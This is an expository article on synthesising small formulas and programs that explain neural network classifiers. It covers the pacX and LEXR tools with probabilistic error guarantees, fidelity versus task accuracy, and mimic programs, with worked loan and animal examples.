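# Small synthesised explanations of neural network classifiers: measured size, accuracy and usefulness

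## What a synthesised explanation is and how it is tested

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and returns one class from a fixed list. The description is a row of numbers or yes/no entries called features, such as an applicant's income and debts, or whether an animal has fins. A neural network computes the class using many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs mostly match a set of labelled examples. An explanation can ignore much of this detail. *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) treats a trained network as a function M from ℝⁿ to a finite set of classes, where n is the number of features.

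A neural network's weights completely determine its decisions, but a person who reads them learns very little about why one loan applicant was approved and another was not. A synthesised explanation is a short formula, rule set or program that a search procedure builds to reproduce the classifier's decisions on some set of inputs. It is one kind of surrogate, a simpler model that people study in place of the classifier. An example is "Approve if income is above 50 and debt is below 50", a rule that a loan officer can check by hand and object to.

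The demand for such explanations comes mostly from decisions about people. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites opaque tools for predicting reoffending that were no more accurate or fair than the judgement of non-experts, and recruitment software that discriminated by age. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. Making an explanation more accurate often makes it harder to understand.

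Vidal and Ferry discuss an objection to synthesised explanations from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that when the stakes are high, people should train a simple model from the start, because an approximate surrogate adds another layer that can be wrong. They also prefer simple models, but think that in many situations a complex model predicts better and still has to be explained. On either view, it matters how often the formula and the network disagree.

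### What the explainer can see

In the black-box setting, the explainer can only send inputs to the classifier and see the predicted classes. Neider and Ghosh give two reasons for working this way. Symbolic reasoning about the internals of a realistic network was computationally infeasible when they wrote, and an outsider may not have access to them.

In the usual procedure, which Guidotti and colleagues call reverse engineering, the explainer queries the black box with a batch of inputs, records its answers, and builds the simple model using those answers as labels instead of the true ones. They also ask whether the explainer can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions. The methods below that search for disagreements on new inputs require querying at will.

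### The whole model, a region, or one prediction

An explanation can aim to cover every input the classifier M might receive, or only the reasons for a single decision. Guidotti and colleagues treat these as separate problems, model explanation and outcome explanation. Neider and Ghosh let the user choose any scope between the two by setting a query region, the part of the input space where the explanation is meant to hold. The region might be a box, or a ball around one applicant. A formula φ is a perfect explanation of class c if, for every input x in the region, x satisfies φ exactly when M(x) = c. Outside the region, φ need not match M. If the region contains every input, φ explains the whole model.

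Shrinking the region makes it easier to find a simple, accurate surrogate, because a complicated boundary between classes looks simpler up close. It can also change the content of the explanation. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on a toy problem with two features, then fitted a linear surrogate inside circles of different radius around the same point. The first feature had a positive coefficient in the widest circle and a negative one in the narrower circles. Two people who each read only one of these surrogates could therefore reach opposite conclusions about that feature, though neither surrogate is wrong. The paper adds that one can always shrink the region until a simple and accurate surrogate exists, but that by then the surrogate is probably not much use.

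Another way to explain a single prediction is to give what Vidal and Ferry call an abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of facts about the input that guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take. These facts only have to be sufficient for the class, whereas a perfect formula for a region must also correctly classify every input in the region that does not belong to the class.

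### Ten loan applicants

In this invented example, a lender has records of ten people who all received loans, so it knows who repaid. Income and debt are in thousands and range from 0 to 100. A network trained on older records classifies each person, and the last column shows the result of applying the two-literal formula from above. A literal is one elementary condition, such as "debt < 50".

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Network | True outcome | income > 50 and debt < 50 |
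|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | approve | repaid | approve |
| 2 | 65 | 30 | approve | repaid | approve |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | approve | repaid | approve |
| 4 | 55 | 10 | approve | repaid | approve |
| 5 | 70 | 45 | approve | defaulted | approve |
| 6 | 40 | 30 | approve | defaulted | refuse |
| 7 | 30 | 60 | refuse | defaulted | refuse |
| 8 | 20 | 45 | refuse | defaulted | refuse |
| 9 | 45 | 70 | refuse | repaid | refuse |
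| 10 | 60 | 85 | refuse | defaulted | refuse |

### Syntax-guided synthesis

Research on writing programs automatically offers one way for a computer to find that formula. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) gave a common definition to several projects in which a programmer states what a program must do, supplies a template for what it may look like, and leaves the rest to a solver. The problem, called SyGuS, has three inputs: a background theory, which fixes the vocabulary (numbers, comparisons, "and", "or"); a specification, which is a logical statement about an unknown function f; and a grammar, which generates the expressions that may stand in for f. The task is to find one of these expressions that makes the specification true.

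When the aim is to explain a classifier, the specification is just a list of examples, such as f(80, 20) = approve and f(30, 60) = refuse. A Microsoft Excel feature that the 2018 review article *Search-based Program Synthesis* uses as an illustration also works from examples. The user types "FreeHafer, N." beside "Nancy FreeHafer", and the solver finds a small text-editing program that fits the example and can fill in the rest of the column.

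The grammar works as the list of allowed forms. For the loans it could be:

- a formula is a literal, or two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "or";
- a literal is "income > 50" or "debt < 50".

The permitted answers are exactly those that these lines can build. *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, 2023) restricts answers this way because it keeps the search small enough to finish and the answers in a form that people can read. A grammar that is too large overwhelms the solver, but one that is too small may contain no solution. The choice of constants matters too, and for tabular data the paper allows only a few thresholds per feature, such as its quartiles.

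The solver then searches the permitted expressions. The simplest method checks them against the examples in order of size, but their number grows exponentially with size, so solvers prune the search. *Search-based Program Synthesis* describes an effective way to do this, which is to keep only one of any two expressions that give the same value on every example so far. With applicants 1 and 7 as the only examples, "income > 50" and "debt < 50" both approve 1 and refuse 7, so the solver can drop one. Once applicant 10 is added, the two expressions give different results for that applicant, and the solver has to restart the enumeration.

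### The loop between learner and checker

Most solvers build up a list of examples instead of taking all possible examples at once. A learner proposes a formula that fits the examples so far, and a checker looks for a counterexample, which is an input on which the formula is wrong. The solver adds each counterexample to the list, and the learner tries again.

On the loan data, with a checker that compares proposals against the network on the ten applicants, the loop could go like this. The learner starts with no examples, so any formula fits, and it proposes the first one it can build, "income > 50". The checker returns applicant 10, whom the formula approves and the network refuses. The learner then proposes "debt < 50", which refuses applicant 10. The checker returns applicant 8, who has a debt of 45 and an income of 20, and whom the formula approves but the network refuses. Neither literal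 alone fits both applicants, so the learner tries a larger formula, "income > 50 and debt < 50". The checker returns applicant 6, whom the network approves but the formula refuses.

The search fails here because applicants 6 and 8 both earn less than 50 and owe less than 50, so no formula in this grammar can classify them differently, as the network does. One solution is a richer grammar. Adding the literal "income > 25" allows the formula "income > 25 and debt < 50", which matches the network on all ten applicants and still has only two literals. The other is to accept some error and keep the formula that misclassifies applicant 6. Neider and Ghosh built their tool, pacX, around this kind of tolerance.

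The loop tends to return short formulas because it enumerates from small to large. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes counterexample-guided search as tending to return the simplest system possible. The formula is the smallest that fits the examples on the list, but it is not necessarily the smallest description of the network. Other formulas of the same size may fit equally well ("income > 35 and debt < 50" also matches all ten applicants). Some solvers do not enumerate by size. For example, Alur and colleagues also tested a stochastic search, which moves from one expression to another by single edits.

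Explaining a network differs most from ordinary program synthesis in how candidates are checked. In ordinary synthesis, the checker is usually a theorem-proving tool that can establish that a candidate is correct for every input. Such a proof isn't possible when the network is a black box, so the checker in Neider and Ghosh's tool runs the network on random inputs and compares its outputs with the candidate's. Bjørner and colleagues omit the outer check. They fix a set of examples in advance, require exact agreement on those, and state that the result carries no guarantee on other inputs.

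### Fidelity, task accuracy and size

Take test inputs x₁, …, x_m, with true labels y₁, …, y_m where somebody knows them, a network M and an explanation g. Then

- fidelity = the share of the m inputs with g(xᵢ) = M(xᵢ);
- task accuracy = the share of the m inputs with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

Guidotti and colleagues define accuracy and fidelity by the same calculation, which compares the explanation's predictions with the true labels for accuracy and with the classifier's predictions for fidelity. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, likewise defines fidelity as the percentage of predictions on which the explanation and the classifier agree.

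For the formula in the table, fidelity is 9 out of 10, since only applicant 6 separates it from the network. Its task accuracy is 8 out of 10, with errors on applicants 5 and 9. The network's own task accuracy is 7 out of 10: it makes the same two errors and also approves applicant 6, who defaulted. So the formula predicts repayment better than the network it is supposed to explain. As a lending rule that counts in its favour. As an explanation it is a defect, because an auditor who wants to know why the network gave a loan to applicant 6 will find that according to the formula it gave none. (Nine out of ten also flatters the formula somewhat, since answering "approve" every time would already agree with the network on six.)

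Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse because many papers write "accuracy" for both. Poyiadzi and colleagues state that they use the two terms interchangeably. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) specify that the rules from *CFIRE*, a method that builds rules for a whole model from explanations of single predictions, explain the predicted class and not the true one. A method can also be optimised for one number and judged on the other. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), which extracts rules from collections of decision trees, the search did not optimise fidelity, and an older method called RuleFit had higher fidelity on most of the datasets.

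Size has no agreed unit. Neider and Ghosh count literals. Bjørner and colleagues count if-then-else statements and, separately, how deeply they nest. Müller and colleagues use formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which consist of "and" groups joined by "or", and count the groups, called terms. Others count rules, features, or non-zero weights in a linear model. The loan formula has two literals, two features and two nested if-then-else statements, but only one term. A formula with fifteen literals in a single term would also have a size of one by that count. Sizes from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing what was counted in each.

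In an ordered list of rules, the reader stops at the first rule that applies, so Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions checked per case is a better measure than the list's total length. They also remark that none of the work they reviewed had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation, which means size was an untested proxy for that time.

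### How the studies are run

Most experiments in this field follow one pattern. Researchers train a small network on part of a public data table, synthesise an explanation from the network's outputs, measure the explanation's size, and check how often it agrees with the network on inputs not used in the search. One of the two tests by Bjørner and colleagues is typical. It uses 768 medical records, each with eight features, to predict a diabetes diagnosis. They trained a network with 722 adjustable weights on 80 percent of the records. It reaches about 78 percent task accuracy, which they describe as close to the best possible on this table. For comparison, they fitted ordinary decision trees to the same examples, and they averaged all results over ten runs.

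The use of public tables and tiny networks makes the results easy to reproduce but provides little direct evidence about large systems. A less obvious weakness is that many studies explain only one network per table. Networks that perform equally well can reach the same predictions for different reasons, and some are harder to explain than others, so a single network may happen to be unusually easy to explain. Müller and colleagues trained 50 equally good models for each of 14 tables, 700 in all, and reported the spread of the results as well as the average.

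### Where the test inputs come from

Fidelity is the probability that g(x) = M(x) when x is drawn from a distribution D, which the researcher chooses. Common choices for D are held-out rows of the original data, points in a neighbourhood of one input, and points spread uniformly over the whole range of the features. The choice of D can greatly change the measured fidelity.

Suppose the loan network in effect approves whenever income exceeds debt, which is consistent with the table. On the ten applicants, the formula "income > 50 and debt < 50" has a fidelity of 90 percent. When incomes and debts are drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, fidelity falls to 75 percent. The network approves half of these cases and the formula approves only a quarter, all of which the network also approves, so they disagree on the remaining quarter. When points are drawn within 10 of applicant 1 on both features,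 incomes range from 70 to 90 and debts from 10 to 30. The network and the formula both approve everyone in this range, so fidelity is 100 percent. Around applicant 6, incomes range from 30 to 50 and debts from 20 to 40. The formula refuses everyone there but the network refuses only one in eight, so fidelity is 12.5 percent.

The improved formula, "income > 25 and debt < 50", has the same problem. It agrees with the network on every applicant in the table but on only about 81 percent of the uniform points. The single literal "income > debt" would have worked everywhere, but the grammar did not allow it. Bjørner and colleagues deliberately rule out such comparisons for tables of data because comparing two features that measure different things is usually hard to interpret. They are usually right, but here the restriction excludes an exact explanation of size one.

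Real experiments show milder versions of the same effect. On the diabetes data, Bjørner and colleagues built some programs from the records nearest to a chosen patient and others from records spread over the whole table. The local programs agreed with the network slightly more often on test records close to that patient, but their advantage shrank and then reversed as the test set widened. To test explanations within a neighbourhood, researchers mostly generate synthetic points. Poyiadzi and colleagues drew 2,000 points uniformly from a ball around the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 synthetic points within a set radius and compares predicted probabilities instead of classes, so the black box must return probabilities.

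Which of these distributions is right depends on the purpose. Uniform points include combinations of features that few real people have. A lender has no reason to care how a formula treats such cases, but an auditor looking for strange behaviour may care a great deal. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires agreement only on plausible inputs, meaning those that lie where real data lie.

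When an explanation covers only a query region, the distribution D used to measure its error needs to be chosen with care. Neider and Ghosh define the error as the probability that an input drawn from D falls inside the region and the formula disagrees with the classifier on it. If D covers the whole input space and the region is small, the error is small however often the formula is wrong inside the region. For example, the box around applicant 6 takes up 4 percent of the loan square, and the formula is wrong on seven eighths of the box. If the points are drawn uniformly from the whole square, the error is only 3.5 percent, and the formula would pass a test that tolerates 5 percent. If they are drawn uniformly from inside the box, the error is 87.5 percent.

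## Formulas with a bound on their error: the pacX experiments

Neider and Ghosh designed pacX to find a formula that is probably almost right. The user sets two numbers. The first, ε (epsilon), is a limit on the formula's error, as defined above. Neider and Ghosh call a formula below this limit an ε-explanation. The second, δ (delta), is the risk the user accepts that pacX returns a formula that breaks the limit. All the pacX experiments used 0.05 for both, so when the tool finishes, the user can be 95 percent confident that the error is below 5 percent.

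Guarantees of this kind are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, hence the tool's name. They go back to a theory of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The 95 percent means that over many runs of the procedure, at most about one in twenty would return a formula with too large an error.

### How many random tests are enough

In each round, the checker in pacX draws a batch of random inputs from the distribution D, and pacX returns the first formula that gets through a batch without a counterexample. The number of inputs a formula must pass in round i is

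rᵢ = (1/ε)(i · ln 2 − ln δ), rounded up.

With ε = δ = 0.05, round 1 needs (ln 2 − ln δ)/ε ≈ 20 × (0.693 + 2.996) ≈ 73.8 inputs, which rounds up to 74.

| Round | Inputs a formula must pass | Upper limit on the chance that a bad formula passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 1.25% |
| 3 | 102 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 130 | 0.16% |

The number grows because every round gives another bad formula a chance to pass by luck. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, by the same two researchers (Ghosh and Neider, 2020), gives the proof for LEXR, a related tool described below. Suppose a formula's error is ε or more. Each random input then exposes it with probability at least ε, so it passes all rᵢ inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^rᵢ. That is at most e^(−ε·rᵢ), and rᵢ is chosen to keep this at or below δ/2ⁱ. The probabilities for all rounds add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and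 so on, which stays below δ however many rounds there are.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, and the number of tests doesn't depend on how many weights or features it has. (Another way to allow for many candidates is to draw one sample large enough for a whole finite class of them, as *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) does for decision trees.)

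pacX rejects a formula after a single disagreement with the network, so it rejects many that meet the 5 percent limit. In round 1, a formula with an error of 4 percent fails about 95 percent of the time, and one with an error of 1 percent fails slightly more than half the time. After each failure, the learner has to find a formula that agrees with the network on the new counterexample and all the earlier ones, so in effect pacX allows errors only on inputs it hasn't drawn.

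The loop can run forever. Neider and Ghosh prove that it ends if the grammar contains a perfect explanation and the learner always returns the smallest formula that fits the counterexamples so far. Such a learner tries formulas in a fixed order from small to large. Each counterexample rules out the current formula, so the learner never goes back to an earlier one. No counterexample can rule out the perfect formula, because it agrees with the network everywhere in the region. Only finitely many formulas come before it, so the learner either finds one of those that passes the test or reaches the perfect formula, which always passes.

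The proof sets no limit on how long this takes. If the grammar contains no perfect explanation, the counterexamples may also eventually rule out every permitted formula, as happened with loan applicants 6 and 8 in the example above.

### When the query region is small

The error is the probability, over the whole of D, that an input falls in the query region and the formula disagrees with the classifier on it. A small region therefore weakens the guarantee, as the box around loan applicant 6 showed. If the region has probability p under D, a formula with an error just below ε can be wrong on nearly ε/p of the region. If p is below ε, every formula is an ε-explanation, including one that is wrong on every input in the region.

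A query can easily be this narrow. Suppose the features are yes/no entries, D makes all combinations equally likely, and the user asks about inputs with five features fixed. The region contains 1 in 32 inputs, or 3.1 percent, so any formula satisfies the definition. The random test would still reject a completely wrong formula about 90 percent of the time, because that is how often 74 inputs include at least one from the region. If the user fixes ten features, the region contains 1 in 1,024 inputs, and a completely wrong formula passes round 1 about 93 percent of the time.

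One remedy is to lower ε. To guarantee an error below 5 percent within the loan box, which covers 4 percent of the square, the user would have to set ε to 0.002. Round 1 would then need 1,845 inputs, of which about 74 would land in the box. Drawing all the inputs from inside the box is simpler, because 74 are then enough.

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, presents a later tool, CLIME, which fits linear surrogates. The user describes the region with a logical constraint, for example that a bank client who is a student must be unmarried and under 35. CLIME then samples evenly or nearly evenly among the inputs that satisfy the constraint, and measures fidelity only on those. It estimates the fidelity to within a margin the user chooses, as long as the fidelity is above a minimum, whereas pacX only passes or fails a formula.

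Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, keep the surrogate fixed and search for a large box around an input in which the surrogate matches the classifier on at least 99 percent of the volume, with 99 percent confidence. As in pacX, their test fails on a single error and gets harder as failures accumulate. After a failure, they shrink the box, whereas pacX looks for another formula, usually a longer one.

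The test permits no errors, so the boxes that pass it usually match on about 99.99 percent of their volume, far more than required. Finding them takes many queries. Havasi and colleagues needed around 15,000 evaluations per input to explain a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on a table with four features, and more than 200,000 on a table with thirty. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem, using equal-sided boxes centred on the input.

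*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) also doesn't require an exact fit for rules that explain a single prediction. It defines a rule's error only over the inputs the rule covers. The solver looks for the rule with the fewest errors on a random sample, within a size limit the user sets, so one example that doesn't fit can't force the rule to grow.

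### A decision tree with a known answer

Neider and Ghosh first tried pacX on a classifier they could read themselves, a small decision tree for Zoo, which is a public table that describes animals by 16 features. The tree classifies an animal as a fish if it has fins and does not breathe air, and uses none of the other 14 features. They used pacX to explain the tree's behaviour on all animals and then on four narrower regions.

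| Query region | Formula for "fish" | Size (literals) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | not breathes and fins | 2 | 0.42 |
| no fins | false | 1 | 0.06 |
| does not breathe | fins | 1 | 0.14 |
| breathes | false | 1 | 0.06 |
| gives milk | not breathes and fins | 2 | 0.44 |

All five answers are correct, and their accuracy on test data was 1.0. For the first query, the checker tried 130 random inputs on average before it certified the formula. The last row describes an animal that doesn't exist, because real animals that have fins and give milk, such as dolphins, breathe air. The formula is still correct, because it describes what the tree would do with any input, and the tree would call this animal a fish.

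This was a very easy case because the tree is itself a formula with two literals. The grammar therefore contained a perfect explanation, and the learner found it almost immediately.

### Three neural networks and no certificates

The main experiment used neural networks from the Python library scikit-learn with default settings. Neider and Ghosh trained them on three public tables: Adult, which contains census records for predicting whether a person has a high income; Iris, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers; and Zoo. Each query concerned the vicinity of one input from the table. The grammar allowed only DNF formulas, with a fixed set of thresholds for each numerical feature. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds, and the results are averages over 300 runs.

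| Table | Size (literals) | Accuracy | Seconds | Learner's share of the time | Random inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.2 | 0.69 | 300 | 96% | 173 |
| Iris | 7.3 | 0.85 | 300 | 98% | 105 |
| Zoo | 6.5 | 0.89 | 300 | 99% | 220 |

The formulas were short, but pacX ran out of time on all three tables. It therefore returned the learner's latest formula without a certificate, so the 95 percent guarantee does not apply to any of these results.

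Formulas this inaccurate would almost never have passed the test anyway. If the accuracy of 0.89 on Zoo means that a formula disagreed with the network on 11 percent of inputs, its probability of passing 74 random tests is 0.89 to the power 74, or about 0.02 percent. With the 15 percent error on Iris, the probability is about 0.0006 percent.

Neider and Ghosh blame the poor accuracy on the time limit. The timings partly support this, since the learner spent nearly all of the 300 seconds searching for a formula that fit all the counterexamples, while the checker needed only 3 to 12 seconds. However, Neider and Ghosh didn't test whether a longer limit would have raised the accuracy.

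More time may not have helped much on Iris. Neider and Ghosh scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, and the thresholds in the formulas they print are all 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the grammar allowed only these three, it divided each feature's range into four intervals and the possible flowers into 4⁴ = 256 boxes. A formula has to classify all the flowers in a box the same way, so no formula can exactly match a network whose class boundary cuts through a box. In that case, the theorem that the loop ends doesn't apply. On Zoo, where nearly all the features are yes/no, a long enough formula could come close to matching any network, so more time might have helped more.

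The choice of region probably made the task harder too. Neider and Ghosh defined the vicinity of an input as everything within a cosine distance of 0.5. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two rows of numbers, so a flower with all four measurements at 0.1 is at distance zero from one with all four at 0.9. The vicinity of either flower includes every other possible flower. At least some of the "local" explanations therefore had to describe the network's behaviour over its whole input space. An advantage of the large regions is that a formula couldn't meet the error limit simply because hardly any inputs fell inside the region.

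A run that times out can still end with a bound on the error. Ghosh and Neider give a formula that calculates the bound from the number of counterexamples in the last round of tests. If 8 of 74 inputs were counterexamples, one could be 95 percent confident that the error is below about 40 percent. They found that in practice the bound could be above 100 percent, which makes it useless.

A simpler solution is to stop the search, keep the last formula and test it on new random inputs. If 110 of 1,000 inputs produced disagreements, the user could be 95 percent confident that the error is below about 13 percent. At the checker's speed in the table, 1,000 queries would have taken roughly 15 to 70 seconds. The test wouldn't have improved the formulas, but it would have given each one an error bound that the user could rely on.

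### What the formulas look like

One of the formulas for Zoo was:

(not feathers and milk) or (backbone and not fins and catsize)

The last literal means that the animal is at least about the size of a cat. The formula appears to describe mammals. The first group fits them well, but the second also includes ostriches, which have a backbone, have no fins and are larger than a cat. The network may have classified large birds as mammals, or this may be one of the formula's errors. The average accuracy is 0.89, so a reader who has only the formula can't tell which, and an auditor would want to follow this up.

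The formula for Adult is harder to read because its thresholds apply to scaled features. "Age < 0.25" means that the person's age is in the lowest quarter of the table's age range, which a user would have to convert back into years. The three formulas that Neider and Ghosh print have 5, 6 and 5 literals, so each is a little shorter than the average for its table.

Neider and Ghosh also ran pacX without the DNF grammar. The learner found formulas much faster, but they were far larger. Accuracy was about the same on Zoo and worse on Adult and Iris. The checker now took most of the time, and Neider and Ghosh think this is because the formulas fitted the counterexamples too closely and kept failing on new inputs. The grammar therefore made the formulas more readable and, by ruling out expressions that merely memorise the counterexamples, more accurate on two of the three tables.

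### How far the results support the claims

According to the abstract, explanations from pacX "with a high probability make only few errors". The theorem supports this for runs that finish. Neural networks are the reason for building such a tool, but the runs on them didn't finish, and the average error was between 11 and 31 percent. The abstract's other main claim, that the explanations are small, holds in all three tables.

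It is unclear whether "accuracy" in these results means fidelity or task accuracy. The difference matters because, if there are two classes and the network gives the true label for 85 percent of people in Adult and the formula for 69 percent, the two could agree on anything from 54 to 84 percent of people, depending on how far their errors coincide. Accuracy probably means fidelity here, because Ghosh and Neider define it as agreement with the network in the LEXR experiments and point out that this differs from the usual definition. Even so, 0.69 is a weak result for a dataset in which about three quarters of the people belong to the more common class. Neider and Ghosh don't compare their formulas with a majority baseline.

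The experiments don't compare pacX with any other explainer either. The paper lists such a comparison as future work, along with trying other network settings. Because the experiments use only default networks, they can't show whether pacX would do better on a smaller or smoother one. The claim that the formulas are "highly interpretable" is based on their number of literals, since nobody outside the project tried to use them.

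### LEXR: the same guarantee for networks that read sequences

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each one. Ghosh and Neider built LEXR to explain recurrent networks that accept or reject a whole sequence, called a "word". Its formulas use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for order to "and", "or" and "not": F (at some point), G (at every point), X (at the next point) and U (until). For example, F(a and X b) is true of any word that contains an a followed immediately by a b. Size here means the number of distinct subformulas, so "a or X a" has a size of three because it contains a, X a and the whole expression.

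LEXR uses the same loop and the same numbers of random tests as pacX. Its learner always returns a smallest formula that fits the counterexamples, as the termination proof requires. The error is defined slightly differently, because the formula must also reject every word outside the query region. If a network accepts words that contain an a, and the user asks about words that contain a b, the correct answer is "contains an a and contains a b".

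The experiments covered six small networks. Three learned artificial rules such as "contains an a", and the other three learned to recognise valid email addresses, balanced parentheses and correct message sequences in a simple communication protocol. All six agreed with their rules on more than 99.9 percent of test words. Ghosh and Neider again set ε and δ to 0.05, allowed 400 seconds per run and repeated each experiment 250 times.

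Unlike the pacX study, this one compared its method, LEXR, with an earlier method by Mayr and Yovine. The earlier method extracts a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for how each symbol moves the machine from one state to another. On the query about words that contain the symbol b, LEXR found the correct formula, of size 5, in about 13 seconds using about 1,400 random words. The automata had 27 states on average, agreed with the network on 98.5 percent of words and took 218 seconds to extract.

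LEXR did much worse on a query that was only slightly harder. The network accepted words that contain an a followed by a b, and the query asked about words that contain a c. The expected formula, F c and F(a and X b), has eight subformulas, which gives it size 8. LEXR ran out of time after 400 seconds with formulas that had an average size of 6.9 and were 57 percent accurate, while the automata had about 44 states and were 99 percent accurate. If the network had learned its rule perfectly, the loop would eventually have ended with a certified formula given more time.

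On balanced parentheses, Ghosh and Neider report 100 percent accuracy for the nine simplest of twelve queries. For six of these, the correct answer is that the network accepts nothing in the region, and in two of those six the region contains no words at all. For the other three, the answer is that the network accepts words with no parentheses. On the remaining three queries, one of which asked about the network's behaviour on all words, LEXR timed out with an average accuracy of 54 percent. Temporal logic can't express the rule for balanced parentheses in general, so no formula can perfectly explain a network that has learned the rule.

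Small regions are a problem here as well. One query covered words consisting only of left parentheses, and LEXR returned the explanation that the network accepts none of them. If the test words were ten random symbols from the three-letter alphabet, only about 1 in 59,000 would fall in this region, and the explanation would pass the test whatever the network did there. The actual sampling can't have been that sparse, because LEXR found that the network accepts words without any parentheses, a region just as small.

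The most useful findings came from networks that had learned their rules imperfectly. The email network was 99.97 percent accurate on about 3,800 random test words. A valid address in this task can't start with a digit, so the expected explanation for words that do is "false". LEXR instead returned a formula about a dot a few places later, because its checker had found several words starting with a digit that the network accepted. Another network was supposed to accept only words in which every a is immediately followed by a b. It made no errors on its test set, but the checker found a word that broke the rule and was still accepted.

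In both cases the counterexamples were direct evidence of a fault, with or without a formula. On several of the email queries where the network misbehaved, the formulas were less accurate than the automata, though the automata had more than 100 states on average. Over all six networks, Ghosh and Neider judge the two methods about equally accurate and LEXR's explanations much smaller.

### Later work

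pacX appears to have no later version and no independent replication. Bjørner and colleagues cite it as work in a similar direction but did not rerun it.

Neider has since also worked on using such formulas as the classifier itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning via Linear Temporal Logic* (Lutz and Neider, 2024) proposes learning a smallest temporal-logic formula for each class directly from labelled sequences, without a neural network. The formula makes the decisions, so there is no question of its fidelity to a network. Lutz and Neider acknowledge that such simple models may generalise less well from their training data.

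## Programs that match a network exactly on chosen examples

A pacX formula that passes its test may still be wrong on up to 5 percent of inputs, and the user doesn't know which ones. Someone who has to account for twenty particular decisions may prefer an explanation that is certain to be right about those twenty. Bjørner and colleagues call such an explanation a mimic program. Given a network f, a grammar, and a finite set of inputs, a mimic program is any program P that the grammar allows and for which P(x) = f(x) on every input x in the set. P may give any answer on other inputs.

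This definition is easy to satisfy. A program that lists the twenty inputs with their classes and returns "refuse" for every other input would qualify, if the grammar allowed it. Bjørner and colleagues describe their explanations as provably correct, but the proof covers only the chosen examples. Whether a mimic program explains anything more depends on how short it is and how often it matches the network's output on new inputs.

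Bjørner and colleagues illustrate the idea with three tiny images. A classifier labels the first as a 7 and the other two as 1s. Given the first two images, a solver might return "if pixel (4,2) is darker than pixel (4,3), then 7, else 1", but this program mislabels the third image. The solver could fix it by adding a comparison with pixel (4,4), or it could return "if pixel (2,2) is darker than pixel (2,3), then 7, else 1", which matches the classifier on all three images with a single comparison. The example shows that more data doesn't always require a longer program. However, the two programs that fit all three images have no pixel in common, so they would direct a reader to different parts of the picture.

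### Two earlier attempts

Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, proposed explaining single predictions with short programs. Programs can express decision trees, rule lists and linear models in one notation, and many people already know how to read code. Their prototype made random variations of an input, recorded the black box's output for each, and looked for a program that reproduced those outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. It searched by simulated annealing, which makes random edits to a program and becomes less likely to accept harmful edits as the search proceeds.

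The prototype allowed only programs with fewer than eight nodes (a node is one operator, feature or constant) and accepted whatever errors remained. A mimic program must make no errors on the sample, but it has no fixed size limit.

Singh and colleagues presented programs for the Adult table and for a table of hospital readmissions. The black boxes were a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features. For the decision tree, they could compare the program with the rules the tree actually used. In the readmission example the two nearly matched, except that the program assumed the patient was alive. They reported no fidelity figures, tested no neural network and left user studies to future work.

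In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) explained a very small neural network that decides whether a simulated car should stop or go, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. The training data followed known rules with 2 percent noise: stop at red within 60 metres, stop at amber between 10 and 80 metres, and otherwise go. For each colour, they tested the network at every whole metre from 0 to 100. They kept the inputs on either side of each change in the network's answer, and the two ends of the range, which gave twelve examples.

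Their synthesiser could not handle even this, because the examples involved too many variables. They therefore kept only the four red-light examples and removed the amber and green inputs. The synthesiser then found the right program: at a red light, stop if the distance is below 60 metres and otherwise go.

The amber examples would have been more interesting, because in them the network stopped between 9 and 78 metres, slightly off the rule in its training data, whereas at red it had learned the limit exactly. The paper's English version of the program also swaps the two answers, so that the car would drive through a red light when close to it and stop when far away. The program is correct, but a reader who doesn't know the programming language would rely on the English version. Paçacı and colleagues did not measure how often the program agreed with the network on new inputs, although they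 suggest doing this with random ones. They report that synthesis failed for networks with less than 90 percent accuracy.

### A grammar for images and a grammar for tables

Bjørner and colleagues used cvc5, a general theorem prover that can also synthesise programs, and kept its task manageable with very small grammars. In the image grammar, the only condition is that one pixel's value is at most another's, and conditions can be combined only with if-then-else statements. The grammar has no constants or arithmetic.

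The grammar is this simple mainly to limit the size of the search. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so even this grammar offers 784 × 784 = 614,656 conditions. Bjørner and colleagues warn that slightly richer grammars can slow the solver enormously. They also think that people can understand "this pixel is darker than that one" more easily than a condition that adds an offset such as 0.29 to one side.

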